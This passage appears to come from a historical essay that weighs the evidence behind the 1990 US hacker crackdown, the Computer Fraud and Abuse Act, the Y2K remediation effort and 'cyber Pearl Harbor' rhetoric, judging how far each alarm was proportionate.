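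BellSouth told the prosecutor, William Cook, that the document had cost $79,449 to produce. EFF's *How BellSouth Calculated $79,000* (1991) reprints the company's letter of 10 January 1990. EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, is a civil liberties group that backed the defence. The letter lists $17,099 for writing, typing, printing and similar work. The other $62,350, or 78% of the total, was the full price of a workstation, a terminal, a printer and software, even though BellSouth could use them for other work. Even the $17,099 was what BellSouth spent on the document, not what it lost, since it still had the file.

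The file's value mattered legally because one of the statutes applied only to stolen property worth at least $5,000. By the time of the trial, the prosecution had abandoned the $79,449 figure. The June 1990 indictment, transcribed in Computer Underground Digest's *June Indictment of Craig Neidorf* (1990), valued the file at about $23,900. It also alleged that other hackers could use the published text to "disrupt or halt 911 service" in parts of the country. An earlier indictment had led to newspaper stories in February that went further, reporting that hackers were already interfering with emergency calls, as Reason's *Closing the Net* recounts.

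Neidorf's lawyers tried twice to have the charges dismissed, and the judge refused both times. In the first ruling in *United States v. Riggs*, Bua (1990) held that a computer file could count as stolen "goods", a question that no court had decided before. In the second, Bua rejected the argument that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered the publication. Both rulings describe the file as valuable and confidential, but these descriptions are not findings of fact, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the charges are true. Bua noted that Neidorf was free to try to disprove them at trial.

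The trial opened in Chicago on 23 July. In his opening statement, Cook called the 911 system a "life line" and the file a "road map" to it (US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, *Transcript of Jury Trial Proceedings*, 1990). John Nagle, a computer scientist helping the defence lawyer, Sheldon Zenner, had collected public documents on the same system. Zenner showed them to the BellSouth manager responsible for the file. One was a pamphlet that anyone with a credit card could order from a toll-free number for $13, and another cost $21. Denning, who was assisting the defence, writes that the manager had never seen the pamphlets and agreed that they held more information than *Phrack* had printed.

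*The Civil Libertarians*, part of science-fiction writer Bruce Sterling's book on the 1990 crackdown, describes a more confused exchange, in which the manager protested that *Phrack* had not copied the pamphlet. She was right. Riggs had taken a different document, so the popular story that the company was selling the stolen file for $13 is slightly wrong. The pamphlets did show that the information was not secret, and other evidence pointed the same way. BellSouth put its "proprietary" notice on every document it wrote, and Riggs had used an account with no password. Telephone security staff had also known since the autumn of 1988 that the file was on a public computer, but they took no legal action until July 1989.

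The text also could not have done what the prosecution feared. Denning found that it contained no passwords, dial-in numbers or network addresses, and did not mention any weakness in the system. On the fifth day, Cook dropped all charges. In *Government Concedes 'Doom' Case*, Schuman (1990) called the outcome an embarrassing defeat for the government. Neidorf had faced up to 65 years in prison, and his defence cost about $100,000.

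Denning blames the prosecutors' reliance on experts who worked for the telephone companies, which were the supposed victims. A neutral specialist could have told the prosecutors about the public documents before anyone was charged.

Although the case collapsed, some of those involved had committed crimes. *Trouble on Electronic Frontier* (1990) called the file "definitely stolen", and Neidorf had admitted in writing that he knew where it came from. Riggs and two others pleaded guilty in Atlanta to charges arising from break-ins at BellSouth. Sterling reports that the three received prison terms of 14, 14 and 21 months. The court also ordered each of them to pay about $233,000, BellSouth's valuation of the passwords and connection details they had taken. After the guilty pleas, nobody examined that figure with the scrutiny that had discredited the price of the 911 file.

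### The raid on Steve Jackson Games

On 28 February 1990, before the trial, Timothy Foley, the Secret Service agent on the Chicago case, repeated the $79,449 figure in a sworn statement to obtain a warrant against Steve Jackson Games, a publisher in Austin, Texas. One of its employees, Loyd Blankenship, ran a bulletin board at home, a computer that others could dial into to exchange messages, and had posted the 911 file there. He also helped to run the company's own bulletin board, Illuminati, which greeted callers by welcoming them to the "secret computer system" of the world's oldest conspiracy. The greeting referred to one of the company's games, but Foley apparently took the board for a hackers' meeting place.

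Agents arrived the next day and took three computers, more than 300 disks and the draft of a book that was close to publication. They kept most of it until late June. The company sued, and in *Steve Jackson Games, Inc. v. US Secret Service* (1993), Judge Sparks found that there had never been any reason to suspect the company or its owner of a crime, and that a few hours of inquiry would have shown it was a legitimate publisher. He also found at least nine factual errors in Foley's statement, including the $79,449 figure and the claim that the 911 file was a computer program. He called the statement "simply sloppy" but not deliberately false, and accepted that the warrant was valid.

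The government lost because of how its agents carried out the warrant. They broke the Privacy Protection Act by keeping unpublished work after they knew that the company was a publisher, and they broke a law on electronic communications by seizing and reading users' stored e-mail. History of Information records that Sparks rejected a further claim that they had "intercepted" the messages, and that an appeal court agreed with him in 1994.

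Denning had reported Steve Jackson's estimate that the raid on his games company cost $195,000 and forced him to lay off almost half his staff. In court, Sparks accepted that eight employees had lost their jobs, but he did not believe the company's accountant. He awarded $8,781 for expenses and $42,259 for lost profit, a total of $51,040, plus $1,000 for each plaintiff under the electronic communications law. He found that publicity about the raid had increased sales after 1990, and the company had even published a game about it. Both the telephone company and the games company had a reason to give a high figure, and in both cases the figure fell once an opponent could challenge it.

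### The intruders who did cause harm

Critics of the crackdown remember these two cases best, and most accounts of them come from its opponents. Denning worked for Neidorf's defence, and Sterling was a friend of the lawyer who publicised the Jackson raid. Donn Parker, who had studied computer crime for 20 years, called Denning's article biased. In his reply, which Denning and colleagues printed with the article, he argued that the public outcry came from very few people and concerned two or three extreme incidents. He wrote that agents went in with force because some suspects had boasted that they would shoot, and that they kept computers because some owners had threatened to bring down the telephone system.

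A much more serious case had already begun in California in 1986, when Clifford Stoll, an astronomer managing computers at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory, looked into a 75-cent discrepancy in the accounts for computer time. He found that someone was using the laboratory's computers to reach military ones. Stoll watched for months and planted fake documents to keep the intruder connected long enough for telephone engineers to trace the call to Hanover in West Germany. The intruder, Markus Hess, had tried to enter about 450 computers and got into more than 30. He and his associates were selling what they found to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service. In 1990 a German court convicted three of them of espionage and gave them suspended sentences of two years or less.

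Hess was more persistent than brilliant. He guessed passwords, tried standard accounts that came with the machines and used known flaws. The 414s had done much the same, and Riggs hadn't needed a password at all. People who warned in 1983 that computers were badly protected were therefore right, even though no teenager could start a nuclear war. BellSouth tightened its security after the break-ins. Reid Skibell's article *The Myth of the Computer Hacker* (2002) argues that most intruders were neither dangerous nor highly skilled. The Hanover case supports the point about skill but not the one about danger, because a moderately skilled intruder found buyers for military information.

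Court records are a poor guide to how many such intruders there were. Companies often hid break-ins to avoid embarrassment, as Parker pointed out, and a prosecution requires that someone notice the intrusion, report it and identify a suspect. The Defense Department measured the first two steps by attacking its own computers. A 1996 GAO report to Congress gave the results of some 38,000 test attacks since 1992. About 24,700 succeeded, and staff detected 988 of those and reported 267, or roughly one successful attack in 93. The testers may have been better than most real intruders, so the ratio does not apply directly to other networks. But if detection and reporting were similarly rare elsewhere, a small number of convictions would be weak evidence of how many break-ins there were.

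### Testing the hacker scare as a moral panic

The hacker scare easily meets Goode and Ben-Yehuda's first criterion, concern. Congress held hearings, newspapers ran frightening stories and the Secret Service searched homes across the country.

Some people were also hostile to hackers. The June indictment described the Legion of Doom as a group that rerouted telephone calls, altered people's credit records and stole money. At the trial Cook made Riggs talk about his past drug use, which was irrelevant to the value of the text file. In *Hackers and the Contested Ontology of Cyberspace* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that "hacker" came to mean a vandal or criminal mostly because the setting had changed, and much less because hackers had. In 1983, however, the public could still like hackers. The boy in *WarGames* is the hero, and Neal Patrick became a minor celebrity.

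Consensus was weaker. Most people probably agreed that break-ins were a problem, but they disagreed about whether teenagers deserved prison for them. Sterling recounts that before the trial, Senator Patrick Leahy spoke up for "the inquisitive 13-year-old" who might grow up to develop important technology. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had found money and lawyers within months of the raids.

Some of the alarm was disproportionate, but not all of it. The alarm over the 911 file was far out of proportion to anything the file could do, and a four-month seizure from a publisher whom nobody suspected was also far out of proportion. Sterling writes that the Atlanta prosecutors argued for prison partly by describing what other hackers had done and what the three defendants might have done. Concern about weak passwords at Los Alamos was reasonable, and the Hanover case justified more concern.

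The alarm was also volatile, flaring up in 1983 and again in 1990. Sterling writes that by 1991 the crackdown's agents were "in severe disarray". Gail Thackeray, one of the campaign's best-known prosecutors, lost her job, and Cook had left public employment by the end of that year.

The crackdown of 1990 fits the definition of a moral panic fairly well, with some doubt about consensus. The broader fear of computer intrusion does not, because the weakness it concerned was real and widespread. Both conclusions can hold because, as Cohen insists, a moral panic can be about a real danger. Critics have good reason to object to what the authorities did to Neidorf and Jackson, but those cases don't show that the intrusions were unimportant.

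Denning proposed that unauthorised entry be at most a misdemeanour if the owner had neglected basic security and the intruder had done little damage. She also pointed to Britain's Computer Misuse Act of 1990, which set a maximum of six months in prison for simple unauthorised access and five years for access to further a serious crime or for malicious damage. American law also distinguished between lesser and graver offences, but it kept its vague central phrase.

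### The law after the alarm

Ohm (2008), in *The Myth of the Superuser*, attributes the breadth of such laws to fear of the "superuser," an imagined computer user whom no technical barrier can stop and who knows every legal loophole. In the abstract, which Schneier reprinted on his blog, Ohm argues that policymakers who fear this marginal figure pass vague laws, which prosecutors then use against ordinary people. On The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, he suggests that Congress dreads an American version of Onel de Guzman, who confessed to writing the ILOVEYOU virus and escaped punishment because Philippine law did not cover what he had done.

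That fear has some justification, since federal prosecutors had faced a similar gap in the law with the 414s. But in both places a narrow statute could have filled the gap. Ohm's argument is strongest where prosecutors stretched the Act to cover people who had not broken into anything. In 2008 a jury convicted Lori Drew, a Missouri woman, of misdemeanours under the Act over a false MySpace profile that had been used to torment a 13-year-old girl, who killed herself. Prosecutors argued that breaking the site's terms of use made the access unauthorised. The Digital Media Law Project records that a judge overturned the conviction because that reading of the law would give people no fair notice of what was criminal.

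The best-known later case concerned Aaron Swartz, a programmer and campaigner for open access to research. In 2010 and 2011 he used the network at MIT to download millions of academic articles from JSTOR, a digital library. Federal prosecutors eventually charged him with 13 felonies, 11 of them under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. He had permission to read JSTOR articles, but he had evaded repeated attempts to block his downloads and connected a laptop inside a wiring cupboard, so this was a harder case than Drew's. The maximum sentences added up to decades, although prosecutors had offered a plea deal of about six months. Swartz killed himself in January 2013, before the trial, so no jury considered whether his access was unauthorised. A bill called Aaron's Law, which would have removed breaches of terms of use from the Act, did not pass.

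The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The court held, by six votes to three, that a person "exceeds authorized access" only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to that person, and that a bad motive is not enough. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that the government's reading would have made criminals of people who did ordinary things such as reading the news on a work computer. The court did not decide whether a written rule can put information off limits or only a technical barrier can.

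In May 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research, meaning work done solely to find and fix flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. This gave some protection to the kind of person who might have found and reported the unchanged passwords at Los Alamos. But a later administration can withdraw the policy, and private companies can still sue. In November 2025 Amazon used the Act, which Congress had written with teenagers and modems in mind, to sue Perplexity, an AI company whose agent shopped on Amazon for its users. The users had given the agent permission to enter their accounts, but Amazon had not, so the dispute was about whose authorization counts.

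## Comparing those who prepared for Y2K with those who did not

The Y2K date change came close to being an experiment, because every country faced the same deadline with much the same software, and some had prepared far more than others. Unlike the price of the text file in the Neidorf case, the Y2K warnings were never tested in court.

### How the fault worked

A program that stores years as two digits and works out in 2000 how long someone has drawn a pension that began in 1970 gets 00 − 70 = −70. The program may stop because its author never allowed for a negative number, or it may pass the −70 to a second program, which works out a wrong payment that a third program sends to the bank. *What Really Happened in Y2K?* (Thomas, 2017) describes how payroll software at Berlin's German Opera took the year 2000 for 1900, treated a child born in 1995 as 95 years old and denied the parents a family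 subsidy. Martyn Thomas ran international Y2K services for the consultancy Deloitte & Touche, so he saw a lot of faulty code, but he also earned his living from the problem.

Some repairs could also spread errors. The thorough method was to expand every year to four digits. A cheaper one, called windowing, kept two digits and had the program read 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, and 20 to 99 as 1920 to 1999. If a supplier's program switched centuries at 30 instead of 20, it would read "25" as 2025 while its customer's program read it as 1925. Programmers had also used 99 as a code for "last record in the file", and some had forgotten that 2000, unlike 1900, was a leap year.

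### Forecasts and costs

In July 1998 Ross Anderson, a computer security researcher, gave Cambridge University odds that he considered typical of engineers working on the Y2K problem. He estimated a 5% chance of serious national disruption, such as a power failure lasting more than two days, and a 15% chance of lesser disruption, such as the failure of some local utilities. He gave a 60% chance of indirect trouble from business failures abroad and a 20% chance of no measurable economic damage.

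The most alarming forecasts concerned embedded systems, the small computers inside lifts, pumps and power stations. The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem recalled in its final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), that experts in late 1998 and early 1999 had expected 2% to 3% of embedded chips to fail. Tests in the last months of 1999, after organisations had spent most of their Y2K money, suggested 0.001%. Thomas cites a British government estimate of 7 billion embedded systems worldwide, so the forecast fell from at least 140 million faulty devices to about 70,000.

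Official forecasts had also become less alarming. The International Y2K Cooperation Center (2000), a coordinating body that worked under United Nations auspices with World Bank money, says in its final report that from September 1999 onwards it predicted few if any serious disruptions. E-Commerce Times reported that the Center expected many errors with a moderate combined effect.

Nobody knows what the work cost. The Senate committee collected most of these estimates:

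| Who made the estimate | What it covers | US dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget | US federal government | 8.34 billion |
| Commerce Department | US government and business | about 100 billion |
| International Data Corporation (IDC) | United States | 134 billion |
| Gartner, a consultancy | United States | 150 to 225 billion |
| International Y2K Cooperation Center | Private sector worldwide | 200 billion |
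| IDC | Worldwide | 320 billion |
| A *Newsweek* journalist | Worldwide | 500 billion |

The estimators had no common method. Many organisations allowed a dollar for every line of code. That was about right in 1996, when repairs to big business systems cost $1 to $2 a line, but automated tools later cut the price to a few cents. Totals also include new equipment that firms would have bought anyway. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States* (Brown and Campbell, 1999), a Commerce Department study, made this point about investment that firms had brought forward. Thomas adds that some suppliers forced customers to upgrade by refusing to certify equipment that had never contained a clock.

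Individual organizations still spent large sums on Y2K. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which had fewer than 2,500 employees, spent $17 million, or at least $6,800 per employee.

### What failed, and when

Some failures happened before 2000. In 1992 Mary Bandar of Winona, aged 104, was invited to join a class of four-year-olds because a computer stored her birth year only as "88". At the end of 1999, card terminals that Racal had made for the bank HSBC rejected valid cards across Britain because they processed dates four working days ahead, which fell in 2000. Retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

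On 1 January, 800 slot machines shut down in Delaware, a South Korean court summoned 170 people to appear in 1900, and a New York video shop billed a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years. More seriously, the Pentagon could not process intelligence from its satellites for two and a half hours. Thomas also lists 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns in Spain, Ukraine, Japan and the United States, but that number is doubtful. The Senate committee listed minor glitches in non-safety systems at seven American plants and trouble with non-critical computers at two Spanish ones. It recorded a loss of nuclear power generation only in Ukraine.

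Y2K managers from governments and large companies met in California in late January to compare their experiences. *Why the Century Date Change Occurred So Smoothly* (Umpleby, 2001) reports that they classed 80% of failures as insignificant, 16% as causing brief interruptions of service and 4% as causing significant ones.

Repairs caused some of the trouble. The Pentagon's satellite failure came from a botched fix. In Milwaukee, software the telephone company had updated for Y2K filled the directory's government listings with errors. An Australian utility replaced its systems so badly that it could not issue accurate bills, ran out of money and needed a rescue from the state government. Any estimate of what the preparations achieved should subtract this damage.

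The worst documented harm occurred in England, where a computer at the Northern General Hospital in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women who had taken a blood test for the risk of Down's syndrome. The error lasted from 4 January to 24 May 2000. Because the risk rises with the mother's age, the hospital told about 150 women, most of them over 35, that their risk was low when it was high. Four of them gave birth to babies with Down's syndrome, and two others made late decisions to have abortions. Staff had noticed odd results but thought the mix of women being tested had changed. An official inquiry, reported in the Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening*, blamed overconfidence in a service that had worked well until then.

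Thomas says the error came to light when a health visitor noticed an unusual number of babies with Down's syndrome. The inquiry credited a routine audit, and the dates support the inquiry's account. Women took the test between the 14th and 18th weeks of pregnancy, so even a woman tested on the first day of the fault would have been only about 38 weeks pregnant when the fault ended.

### The case that most of the money was wasted

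The Australian economist John Quiggin published his doubts in 1998 and 1999, so they were not based on hindsight. In *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2004) accepts that the repairs prevented some relatively minor problems but argues that most of the money was wasted. He argues that "fix on failure", repairing faults when they appear instead of searching for them beforehand, would have been enough for all but a few critical systems.

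His main evidence is that those who did little to prepare did not suffer notably more than the countries and companies that had spent heavily. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. That November Taskforce 2000, a British business group, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the date change. Much of eastern Europe had more pressing problems and almost ignored Y2K. Small businesses everywhere lagged behind large ones in their preparations.

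Quiggin also says the outcome was predictable by mid-1999. Gartner expected 35% of failures to happen during 1999, as accounting systems began to handle dates in 2000, and 65% on or after 1 January 2000. Since nobody had reported a critical system failure in 1999, Quiggin's best estimate of critical failures in 2000 was also zero.

That inference is reasonable but weaker than it looks. If failures are independent and three are expected in a year, the chance of seeing none is about one in 20 (e^(−3) ≈ 0.05). A 1999 with no critical failures was therefore compatible with an expected number as high as three, which would imply five or six in 2000 by Gartner's proportions (3 × 65/35 ≈ 5.6). Accounting software was also an imperfect guide to machinery, because Gartner expected failures of embedded systems to cluster around the date change itself. Still, five or six critical failures worldwide would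 not have justified checking every fax machine.

Quiggin argues that, if the money was wasted, lopsided incentives help explain why so many sensible people spent it. He thinks consultants amplified the problem but did not invent it. A manager who argued for fixing systems only after they failed would get little credit for saving money and all the blame if something broke. A manager who paid for a full check ran no such risk, because people could always attribute a quiet New Year to the check. Fear of lawsuits strengthened these incentives in the United States and, to a lesser extent, in other English-speaking countries. Quiggin found the most zealous programmes in these countries.

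### Why the unprepared came through

Defenders of the spending have offered several reasons why the unprepared did well. Most of these defenders, including the Senate committee, the Cooperation Center and Thomas, were judging their own work, so each reason needs checking separately.

Software makers' patches reached careless customers too. Umpleby adds that only six to eight manufacturers made the control systems that balance loads in power networks and pipelines, so a few companies could fix a large share of the world's riskiest equipment. He also reports that when Italy's new Y2K coordinator began telephoning the main utilities, they told him the work was already done. Multinational companies had apparently been helping them for some time, and nobody had told the government.

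Some small failures support this explanation, because they affected people who had not installed a patch. American merchants who had not installed a free upgrade to their CyberCash software charged customers twice. In Kazakhstan, air conditioning and lifts failed in government buildings that lacked the manufacturer's upgrade.

Quiggin doubts that patches could have mattered so much if, as the public had heard, engineers needed to check vast numbers of individual devices. That is a good objection to the original warnings, but by late 1999 the early testers had found that the serious risks lay in a small number of places, and latecomers could go straight to those. He also argues that if relying on other people's work served Italy so well, Australia could have done the same. This objection is harder to answer. Not every country could have waited, since someone had to do the testing, but a medium-sized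 one probably could have.

**Less reliance on computers.** The Cooperation Center compared Y2K spending in 50 countries, adjusted for how many automated systems they had. Nobody had counted the systems, so it used telephone lines as a proxy. The countries that depended most on computers had generally spent the most, and spending ranged from $318 a line in Sweden to $2 in Bulgaria. In 1999 the United States spent $195 a line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38.

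By these figures, which cover only 1999, Italy spent half as much as America in proportion. IDC put the American total for all years at $134 billion, about four times its 1999 figure of $34 billion, whereas Italy started late and probably spent most of its money in that one year. Over the whole period, America could have spent as much as eight times what Italy did, in proportion.

Quiggin accepts that very poor countries had few computers to fail, but calls that explanation "absurd" for Italy. He is right that Italy had many computers. It spent perhaps an eighth as much, proportionally, as the big spenders and had no serious trouble, which is real evidence that they could have managed with less.

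**Countries that started late made focused repairs.** The UN first brought national coordinators together in December 1998. About 120 countries sent delegates, "probably half of whom weren't sure why they were there", as John Koskinen, who ran the American effort, recalled. By June 1999 more than 170 countries took part, and nearly all had a serious programme. The Senate committee thinks outsiders underestimated how much the latecomers repaired in the last two months. Some latecomers also set their clocks back, which only postponed the problem, or ran equipment by hand.

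Russia and Ukraine are the clearest cases. In the spring of 1999, engineers learned that the systems monitoring the two countries' nuclear reactors could not handle the change of date to 2000. Shutting the reactors down would not have solved the problem, because a reactor needs electricity for cooling long after it stops. American and European organisations helped repair the essential equipment, and operators could run coal- and gas-fired plants manually.

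This evidence shows that these countries did some preparation, but it also supports much of Quiggin's argument. He himself writes that Italy repaired only critical systems. If a short, late effort on critical systems was enough, checking everything else was largely unnecessary.

**Unreported failures.** Companies had no reason to publicize their Y2K failures. The Senate committee noticed that 32 countries, including Britain, Germany and Australia, had reported no incidents to the Cooperation Center's website, although reliable news services had described many in those countries. The committee's own list, which it could not verify item by item, includes malfunctions at more than 15% of small businesses in France and failures at about 5% of private firms in Britain. These figures cover different kinds of firm, so they cannot show that British preparations worked better.

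There were clearly more failures than the public heard about. But if a firm could correct a fault before its customers noticed, fix on failure had worked. Koskinen's council unintentionally made the same point when it reported that more than 70% of companies had met Y2K glitches before the date change, and that the public had been unaware of virtually all of them. Unreported failures help the defenders' case only where a fault did damage without anyone noticing, as in Sheffield.

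The best evidence for defenders of the Y2K preparations is the faults found in testing. The British defence ministry found a fault in the firing equipment of the Rapier anti-aircraft missile that would have stopped it from responding to an attack. In mid-1998, a Swedish nuclear utility set its computers to 1 January 2000, and they shut down the reactor. When Chrysler ran the same test at a car plant in 1997, the security system would not let anyone in or out, and the time clocks stopped working.

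Test results also show how rare such faults were. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers. About 83 used dates, and roughly three of those (4%) went wrong. Kraft considered all its controllers critical because it must destroy any food that may have been undercooked, so finding those three was probably worth the trouble. A firm that could tolerate a day's stoppage might reasonably have waited.

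### How far the comparison should move a reader

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that most of the Y2K spending was wasted and that it was needed. As an illustration, suppose also that the unprepared had a 0.95 probability of avoiding serious trouble if most of the spending was wasted, but only 0.10 if it was needed and they really were unprotected. Learning that they avoided serious trouble would then multiply the odds in favour of "wasted" by 0.95/0.10 = 9.5, raising the reader's probability from 50% to about 90%.

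But the unprepared may have been protected by other people's patches and their own late repairs. Suppose that, if the spending was needed, there was still a one-in-three chance that they were as safe as everyone else. The probability that they come through is then (1/3 × 0.95) + (2/3 × 0.10), or about 0.38. The evidence now multiplies the odds of "wasted" by only 0.95/0.38 = 2.5, and the undecided reader ends at about 71%. A programmer who had seen dangerous faults in tests and started with a 20% chance of "wasted" would end at 38%.

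The replies are less convincing for small firms, since nobody sent engineers to help them. If the chance of such protection is one in ten instead of one in three, the undecided reader would end up about 84% confident in Quiggin's view. The comparison therefore favours Quiggin, more strongly for small firms than for countries.

### Claims that no event can refute

Hardly anyone involved changed sides after 1 January. Part of the reason is a general problem in computer security, which Cormac Herley of Microsoft describes in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016). To refute the claim "you are not secure unless you do X", somebody would have to find a system that is secure without X. But "secure" means that nothing bad will happen in future, which nobody can observe. Herley has used a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for 15 years without incident, but this does not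 prove that a longer one is unnecessary, because an attack may still come.

As a result, a new kind of attack can justify adding a precaution, but even a long quiet period can't justify dropping one. People also easily mistake a measure that is enough to prevent harm for one that is necessary.

Herley's argument does not cover predictions with a stated time limit, such as those about Y2K. The forecast that civilisation would collapse on 1 January could be proved wrong, and it was. Likewise, if an unrepaired till worked normally throughout 2000, it had not needed repair to get through the year. If a repaired till worked, that showed only that the repair was sufficient, not whether it was necessary. The argument over Y2K therefore depends heavily on those who did not prepare.

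People can still remove the time limit afterwards. In *Y2K aftermath*, a column from early 2000, Robin Guenier says that those who did little and escaped were lucky, like someone without insurance whose house doesn't burn down. Guenier ran Taskforce 2000, which had told travellers to avoid Italy. Luck can explain why one business escaped, but not why so many did. The United States had more than 23 million small businesses. If one in ten had done nothing, and each of those had run a 1% risk of serious failure, about 23,000 would have been in serious trouble in January.

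Guenier makes a better argument about what people could have known beforehand. Insurers, whose business is assessing risk, would cover Y2K only on near-impossible terms. He concedes that companies perhaps spent too much, but thinks ignoring the danger before anyone understood it would have been irresponsible. Whether that argument holds for late 1999 depends on what an organisation could have learned by inspecting its own equipment.

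### Anderson's inspection of Cambridge University

Anderson's *The Millennium Bug* (1999), finished three weeks before the deadline, reports what the University of Cambridge found when it checked its more than 130 departments, institutes and colleges for Y2K problems. He thought they were a good sample of small and medium-sized organisations, since the colleges in effect ran hotels, the medical departments treated patients, and the engineers operated dangerous machinery.

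Most systems had no fault. Many of the rest, mainly PCs, only needed their date reset in January. Others would record a wrong date that did not matter, or were home-made instruments that their owners could fix later. Suppliers had delivered patches for all the affected major equipment, such as scanners. The university had replaced the handful of devices that had no patch, but none of them would have caused a catastrophe by failing. If an electronic door lock had stopped working, for example, a locksmith could have fitted an ordinary one in half an hour.

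The survey also revealed some opportunism. Several departments said they needed to replace PCs that others proposed only to reset, and one asked for a new microwave oven for its staffroom.

Anderson concluded that the university would not have been much worse off if it had done nothing, and that a small business owner who ignored the problem was acting rationally. He had been more worried in 1996, when the possibility of chaos helped persuade him to buy a secluded house with a well and a wood stove. He now expected that many things would break but that few of the failures would matter.

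Anderson's forecast was a good one, based on inspection and published before the outcome was known. He was a little too pessimistic, since he expected major accidents at some industrial plants abroad and would not have been surprised if a big company had collapsed. The forecast also has limits, since doing nothing was safe for Cambridge partly because manufacturers had already done the work on its most expensive equipment. Anderson also noted that most of the genuine faults were in the clinical and life science departments. A wrong date printed on a heart recording does no harm if a doctor reads it the same day, but the Sheffield computer used its dates to calculate a risk.

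Anderson writes that his warnings in 1997 and 1998 received massive coverage, but journalists found his new, reassuring conclusion boring. American officials had a similar experience. By November 1999 they had good reason to expect very few serious disruptions around the world, but the press answered "Good news is no news" when someone asked why it had not published this.

### The American laws of 1998 and 1999

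Cambridge's biggest problem was its suppliers. Anderson complains that their letters seemed to have been written by lawyers and promised nothing a customer could rely on. Hundreds of British hospitals had to write separately to the same manufacturers and received the same evasive answers, and the government agency responsible for medical devices had refused to set up a central clearing house for the information.

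The US Congress tried to ease the fear behind such letters. The Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act of October 1998 limited companies' liability for good-faith statements about their Y2K readiness. It also eased the worry that competitors might break antitrust law by sharing information. The Y2K Act of July 1999 dealt with lawsuits over Y2K failures. Congress meant it to discourage frivolous claims and to get customers and suppliers to settle their problems before, or instead of, going to court.

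The Senate committee credits both laws, which its leaders had promoted, with encouraging cooperation. Nearly every business on the web eventually posted a statement about its readiness, and trade associations passed on what their members had learned, but nobody measured how much of this the 1998 law caused. The Cooperation Center found that most private organisations still kept the details of their databases from outsiders, partly for fear of liability. The law probably produced more assurances than test results, although details about particular products, such as medical devices, helped other people most.

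The effect of the 1999 law is even harder to judge. There were few serious failures, so there were few lawsuits to discourage. If Quiggin is right that fear of the courts drove much of the overspending, a limit on liability could have saved a lot of money, but this one came less than six months before the deadline.

### Which systems needed the work

Large systems that handled money needed repair in advance. In 1986, Anderson worked for a bank that was installing accounting software with two-digit years. His manager pointed out that 180-day deposits would fail 180 days before the millennium, followed by 90-day deposits and finally ordinary accounts. The bank told Anderson that the directors had already approved the plan. He resigned, and the bank later spent a fortune on repairs. Waiting for such a system to fail would have been reckless, because changes to it can take years. Quiggin, in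 *Y2K*, a post written 25 years later, agrees that the work was needed on systems that were critical to an organisation and where exact timing was essential.

Preparation was also justified where equipment has to work the first time, as a missile does, and where a wrong answer looks like a right one. Fix on failure works only if someone notices the failure. In Sheffield, nobody noticed the program's wrong answers for 20 weeks, although it was neither large nor expensive by a bank's standards.

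For most small firms, and for devices that only display or print a date, searching for Y2K faults was not worth the cost. Their owners could write invoices by hand for a few days or reset a clock. Brown and Campbell had expected firms in competitive markets to do roughly this, spending enough to avoid significant losses and accepting the risk of some failures.

Embedded systems are an intermediate case. Nobody could know that so few would fail until engineers had tested a good number of them, so the early tests were worth paying for even though the results were mostly reassuring. Repeating those tests in one organisation after another was much less useful.

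Nobody has worked out how the total cost divides among these groups, so the share that was wasted is unknown. Australia's official account of a programme that supposedly cost A$12 billion ran to 17 pages and did not weigh costs against benefits. The American council's report was longer but did not do so either. To weigh them, researchers would have had to compare similar firms that had and hadn't prepared, and record what broke, how long the repairs took and what they cost. Most governments closed their Y2K offices within months, and Quiggin still knows of almost no peer-reviewed research on the question.

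## Studies of press coverage and political speech

Hardly anyone measured what the Y2K repairs achieved, but speeches and newspaper articles from the time survive, so researchers can still check who raised an alarm and in what words. Much of the systematic research is on American warnings of a catastrophic cyberattack, and a good deal of it traces the use of a single phrase.

### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

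The technology writer Winn Schwartau coined "electronic Pearl Harbor" in 1991, comparing a future attack on computers to Japan's surprise attack on the American fleet in 1941. Officials adopted the phrase within a few years. Techdirt's *The Politicians Who Cried 'Cyber Pearl Harbor' Wolf* lists uses by John Deutch, the director of the CIA, in June 1996 and by Jamie Gorelick, the deputy attorney general, a month later. It mistakenly gives Deutch's remark as the earliest public use, five years after Schwartau's.

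The best-known use of the phrase "cyber Pearl Harbor" came from Leon Panetta, the US secretary of defense, in an October 2012 speech to business executives in New York. In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack*, Panetta (2012) warned that attackers who gained control of "critical switches" could derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals, contaminate the water of major cities or shut down the power grid across large parts of the country. He used the phrase for the worst case, in which attackers would do several of these things at once, together with a physical attack. He said the result would be "an attack that would cause physical destruction and the loss of life".

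Panetta used "could" with nearly every verb in that passage and gave no probability or date, although he called the situation "a pre-9/11 moment". He had better evidence for smaller claims. Two months earlier, a virus called Shamoon had ruined more than 30,000 computers at the Saudi state oil company, and he said that intruders had already got into some of the systems that control American utilities and transport. He also said that people probed the Pentagon's networks millions of times a day, but that count was as uninformative as the "hundreds of thousands" of 2008. He then asked Congress to pass the Cybersecurity Act of 2012.

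*Cyber Pearl Harbor* (2019), by the communication researchers Sean Lawson and Michael Middleton, traces the use of that phrase from 1991 until just before Russia's interference in the 2016 presidential election. They combined content analysis with a close reading of the rhetoric. Throughout those 25 years, the phrase nearly always referred to catastrophic physical damage from an attack on power, water or similar systems. Government officials did most to spread it, and the news media repeated their claims uncritically, even though the claims often lacked evidence and were vague about who would attack.

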